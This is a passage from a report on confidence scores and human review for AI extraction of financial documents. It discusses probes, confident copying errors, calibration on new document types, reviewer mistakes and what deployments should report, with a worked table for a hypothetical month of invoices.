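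| FinMME (charts and figures) | 41.8% | 0.3% | 9.0%, BICR |

BICR is a probe that compares the model's internal state when it is given the real picture with its state when it is given a blank one. It helped on FinMME, and p(True) helped on MME-Finance. On FinChart-Bench, where the models were most accurate, none of the seven scores beat the one that needs no extra computation.

These figures use thresholds chosen on the test answers themselves, so a firm that has to set its threshold beforehand should expect lower coverage. All five models also shared one threshold, which puts the better models at a disadvantage. With its own threshold and one of the probes, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 94.4% of the FinChart-Bench questions within the 20% error limit. But it got only 23.5% of all the questions wrong, so the probe had to remove few errors. With a shared threshold and a 5% error limit, the three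 scores with published figures allowed at most 0.6% coverage on any dataset.

If a firm sets the threshold with labelled answers, only the ranking of the scores matters, so badly calibrated token scores can work. The free score reached 39.2% this way. The financial study argues that a threshold needs calibrated scores and that ranking alone isn't enough, which is true of a fixed cut-off such as 0.8.

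Token scores also helped in two tests on simpler material, Dmitriev and Liba's on shirt numbers and Hobelsberger and colleagues' on short passages. In both, the answers were short and the model had little to read, so it had fewer places from which to copy a wrong value. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested answer-token probability and six other signals on questions about ordinary images, and found that confidence can change substantially while the answer stays the same.

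### Errors with high token scores

A token score can miss an error if the model considers only the wrong answer, and this happens in several ways on business documents.

A model can give high token scores to an answer it has copied accurately from the wrong line. For example, a utility bill shows last month's balance of $212.40 above this month's charge of $96.15. Asked for this month's charge, the model copies $212.40. The print is sharp, so once the model has selected that line, it gives every digit a probability near 1.

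Jin and colleagues show four real examples of confident errors. On a broadcast confirmation, Gemini gave the issue date as 08/06/2020 with a stated confidence of 0.995. That date came from the time stamp in the page footer, and the correct date was 07/21/2020. On a payment notice, it gave the name of the company that paid instead of the customer billed, with a confidence of 0.988. Their combined system scored these answers 0.083 and 0.145 because the values were in unusual places for those fields.

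The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their system, so they don't show how common such errors are. The examples also use stated confidence rather than token scores. A token score might have done better on the dates if the model had assigned them similar probabilities, though averaging over all the tokens in a date could still hide a low score on one of them.

The model can misread text and still give a plausible answer, such as $4,378.50 when the document says $4,318.50. Both are ordinary amounts, so the wrong one doesn't look odd. Kumar is referring to this kind of error when he attributes errors to the document.

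Arithmetic can catch some of these errors. If the same invoice has a subtotal of $3,925.91 and tax of $392.59, the correct total is their sum, and the misread total is $60 too high. The check can't help with a misread name or invoice number. It can also flag a correct reading if the supplier added up the figures wrongly. Jin and colleagues found that their rules added little on the three datasets, but they expect the rules to help more with account numbers that contain check digits.

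Token scores can miss errors caused by misleading context. Suppose a contract file contains the current agreement and an old amendment that the parties later cancelled. The amendment sets the notice period at 60 days, and the model gives that as its answer. The model has read the amendment correctly, so there is no reason to expect a lower token score.

Setiawan measured how models respond to such text, using questions about Wikipedia passages and three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models were told to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing from all five passages, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage had a false name, date or number in place of the true answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the false detail. Asking the models to reason about the evidence before answering lowered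 the answer rate only to 37.8%.

Another safeguard compared each answer with the same model's answer without any passages, and declined to answer if the two conflicted. The models then answered 13.3% of the misleading questions, but they also answered only 33.4% of the questions with good evidence, down from 79.3%. This method would be of little use for invoices, because a model's training data would not include what a supplier charged last week.

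Setiawan's models stated their confidence, so the study doesn't directly test token scores. It does show that a model can detect missing evidence and still accept false evidence that reads well. Real files may also contain both the old and the new notice period, which would give the model a chance to detect the conflict, but in Setiawan's test the other passages never contained the answer.

A model may answer a question that the document doesn't answer. For example, a firm might ask for the late-payment penalty in a contract that doesn't have one, and the model might return 1.5% a month because that rate is common in contracts. Setiawan's result for missing evidence is encouraging for this kind of error, at least when models are explicitly told they may decline. Without that instruction, one of the three models answered 26.7% of the unanswerable questions from one dataset.

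Extraction software has a slot for every field, so a model often has less room to decline to answer. A simple check is to search for each extracted value in the page's OCR text. In Jin and colleagues' test, 14.6% of the values that Qwen extracted from DocILE had no match there. Some of these were probably correct values that OCR had misread or split, so the check can send correct answers to review. It also can't catch a penalty rate copied from a different clause.

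A model can even answer without using the document. In the financial study, the researchers replaced each chart with a random image and recorded whether the first token of the answer changed. It stayed the same in about a quarter of the FinMME cases. Only 42% of those answers were correct, but p(True) averaged 0.72 on them and another self-rating averaged 0.91. BICR, which the researchers had trained to detect when the image made no difference, averaged 0.49. The researchers didn't report the probability the model assigned to the answers themselves in these cases, but there is little reason to expect it to be low, because a model answering from habit can still assign very high probabilities to its tokens.

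BICR showed no advantage on FinChart-Bench in the same test. On that benchmark, 61% of the answers that didn't rely on the chart were correct, since many could be worked out from the question's text. Lack of support from the page is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong.

### New types of document

Classifiers that combine many signals can fail on new documents, just as recalibrations can. Kumar trained his classifier on invoices and applied it unchanged to 828 fields from CORD, a collection of shop receipts. Its AUROC fell from 0.928 on invoices to 0.858 on the receipts, but it still ranked the fields fairly well.

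The scores were much further off on the CORD receipts, with an ECE of 0.237. Because GPT-4o got 88.6% of the receipt fields right, overconfidence can account for at most 0.114 of that error. More than half of it must come from scores that were too low. A threshold chosen on the invoices would have sent many correct receipt fields to review. Recalibration cut the ECE to 0.025, but it used labels from the receipts, although Kumar calls the transfer "zero-shot". He gives no separate result for token scores on CORD.

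Jin and colleagues' system depends more heavily on familiar documents, because layout signals account for about half of its decisions. When a new supplier's invoice is unlike any in the archive, the system relies on where a field usually appears across all documents. Its scores then tend to drop, and the invoice goes to a person. They argue that this is safe and that banks mostly see the same forms again. Both points are plausible, but the coverage figures don't separate familiar layouts from new ones. A firm that adds suppliers every week could have to review much more than the table suggests.

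The shift between training and test data was far larger in the financial study, where the researchers trained all four probes on everyday photographs and applied them to charts and financial documents. On Chinese documents, two of the probes had AUROCs of 0.473 and 0.506, no better than guessing, while BICR had an AUROC of 0.572. The probes' scores were still better calibrated than most of the prompt-based scores.

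That study also shows how combined results can hide a decline. For all five models together, the AUROC of p(True) rose from 0.737 on English documents to 0.774 on Chinese ones, but it fell within four of the five models. One model got only 6.9% of the Chinese questions right, and a combined AUROC goes up when a score is lower on a weak model's answers, which doesn't help a firm that uses only one model.

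A review threshold on raw token scores can fail on a new supplier's documents, even though this method has no trained classifier that can go out of date.

### Whether reviewers correct the errors

Sending a wrong answer to a person helps only if the person corrects it. The extraction studies above end when the software accepts or rejects a field, so they don't measure reviewers' mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes measuring them, but the paper is theoretical and contains no measurements.

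Lonkar separates four outcomes of a review. The reviewer can correct an error, accept an error, change a correct value, or pass an unclear case to someone else. Most accounts of human review cover only the first.

An error is harder for a reviewer to spot when the extracted digits match those on the page. If the software highlights "$3,925.91" for checking, the reviewer has to notice the word "subtotal" beside it to catch the mistake. In one of Lonkar's made-up examples, a bank statement prints a payroll payment as (480,000.00), where the brackets mean money going out. A system that records it as a positive amount gets the digits right but the sign wrong. Lonkar therefore wants reviewers to see the part of the page around the value, the text exactly as printed, the row and column it came from, and the result of any arithmetic check.

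A weak score also fills the review queue with correct answers. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong and its scores have an AUROC of 0.705. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the lowest-scoring fifth of answers contains about 45% of the errors, but only 11% of that fifth is wrong. A reviewer who finds that nearly nine out of ten flagged answers are correct may start to approve them by habit. A firm can test for this by adding answers with known errors to the queue.

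Reviewers' mistakes also change which answers are worth checking. Lonkar subtracts r, the probability that an answer is still wrong after review, from the cost-based threshold. If a check costs $1, an error costs $10, and 5% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Using the same r for every answer is too simple, because a reviewer who overlooks one error in ten leaves a 1% chance of error in an answer that was 90% likely to be right and a 5% chance in one that was 50% likely. If r varies in this way, the threshold is 0.89, so reviewers' mistakes lower it less than a fixed r suggests.

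### What a deployment should report

Jin and colleagues tested systems they had built themselves, and so did Kumar. Both used public datasets, so others can repeat the tests, but neither measured performance in a working accounts department. Snowflake's evidence that Arctic-TILT gives well-calibrated scores also came from the model's developers, and it doesn't show how many errors a review queue would catch. A buyer would need figures from actual use, including what happened after people reviewed the flagged fields.

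Lonkar proposes reporting the share of answers that a deployment accepts, the rate of critical errors among them, and the time people spend on the rest. Critical errors are those that matter most for the task, such as a wrong amount, account number or currency. Lonkar also suggests reporting how often reviewers accept errors and how often they change correct values.

The next table shows why critical fields need their own column. It describes a hypothetical month with 1,000 invoices of ten fields each. The system gets 5% of the fields wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see and wrongly change 1% of the correct values.

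| | All fields | Amounts and account numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Accepted without review | 8,000 | 1,700 |
| Accepted and wrong | 80 | 51 |
| Checked by a person | 2,000 | 300 |
| Wrong and corrected | 378 | 44 |
| Wrong and approved | 42 | 5 |
| Correct but changed | 16 | 3 |
| Wrong at the end | 138 | 59 |

The firm could truthfully report 80% coverage with a 1% error rate among accepted fields, even though the rate for amounts and account numbers is 3%. Review corrects 76% of all errors but only 44% of the critical ones. At 30 seconds per check, the review takes about 17 hours.

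Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each type of critical error, and good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding one. An upper bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate, would have to fall within each limit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of amounts are wrong, a firm would have to check about 2,995 independent amounts and find no errors.

The firm should also report results separately for known and new suppliers. To test fairly on new suppliers, it has to keep all of their invoices out of the data used for training and for setting the threshold. If it splits the pages at random, invoices with the same layout end up in both sets, and the score looks better than it will on the next new supplier. The firm should test again whenever it changes the model, OCR program, prompt or threshold. Lonkar recommends first running each new version alongside the existing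 process, without letting it make any payments.
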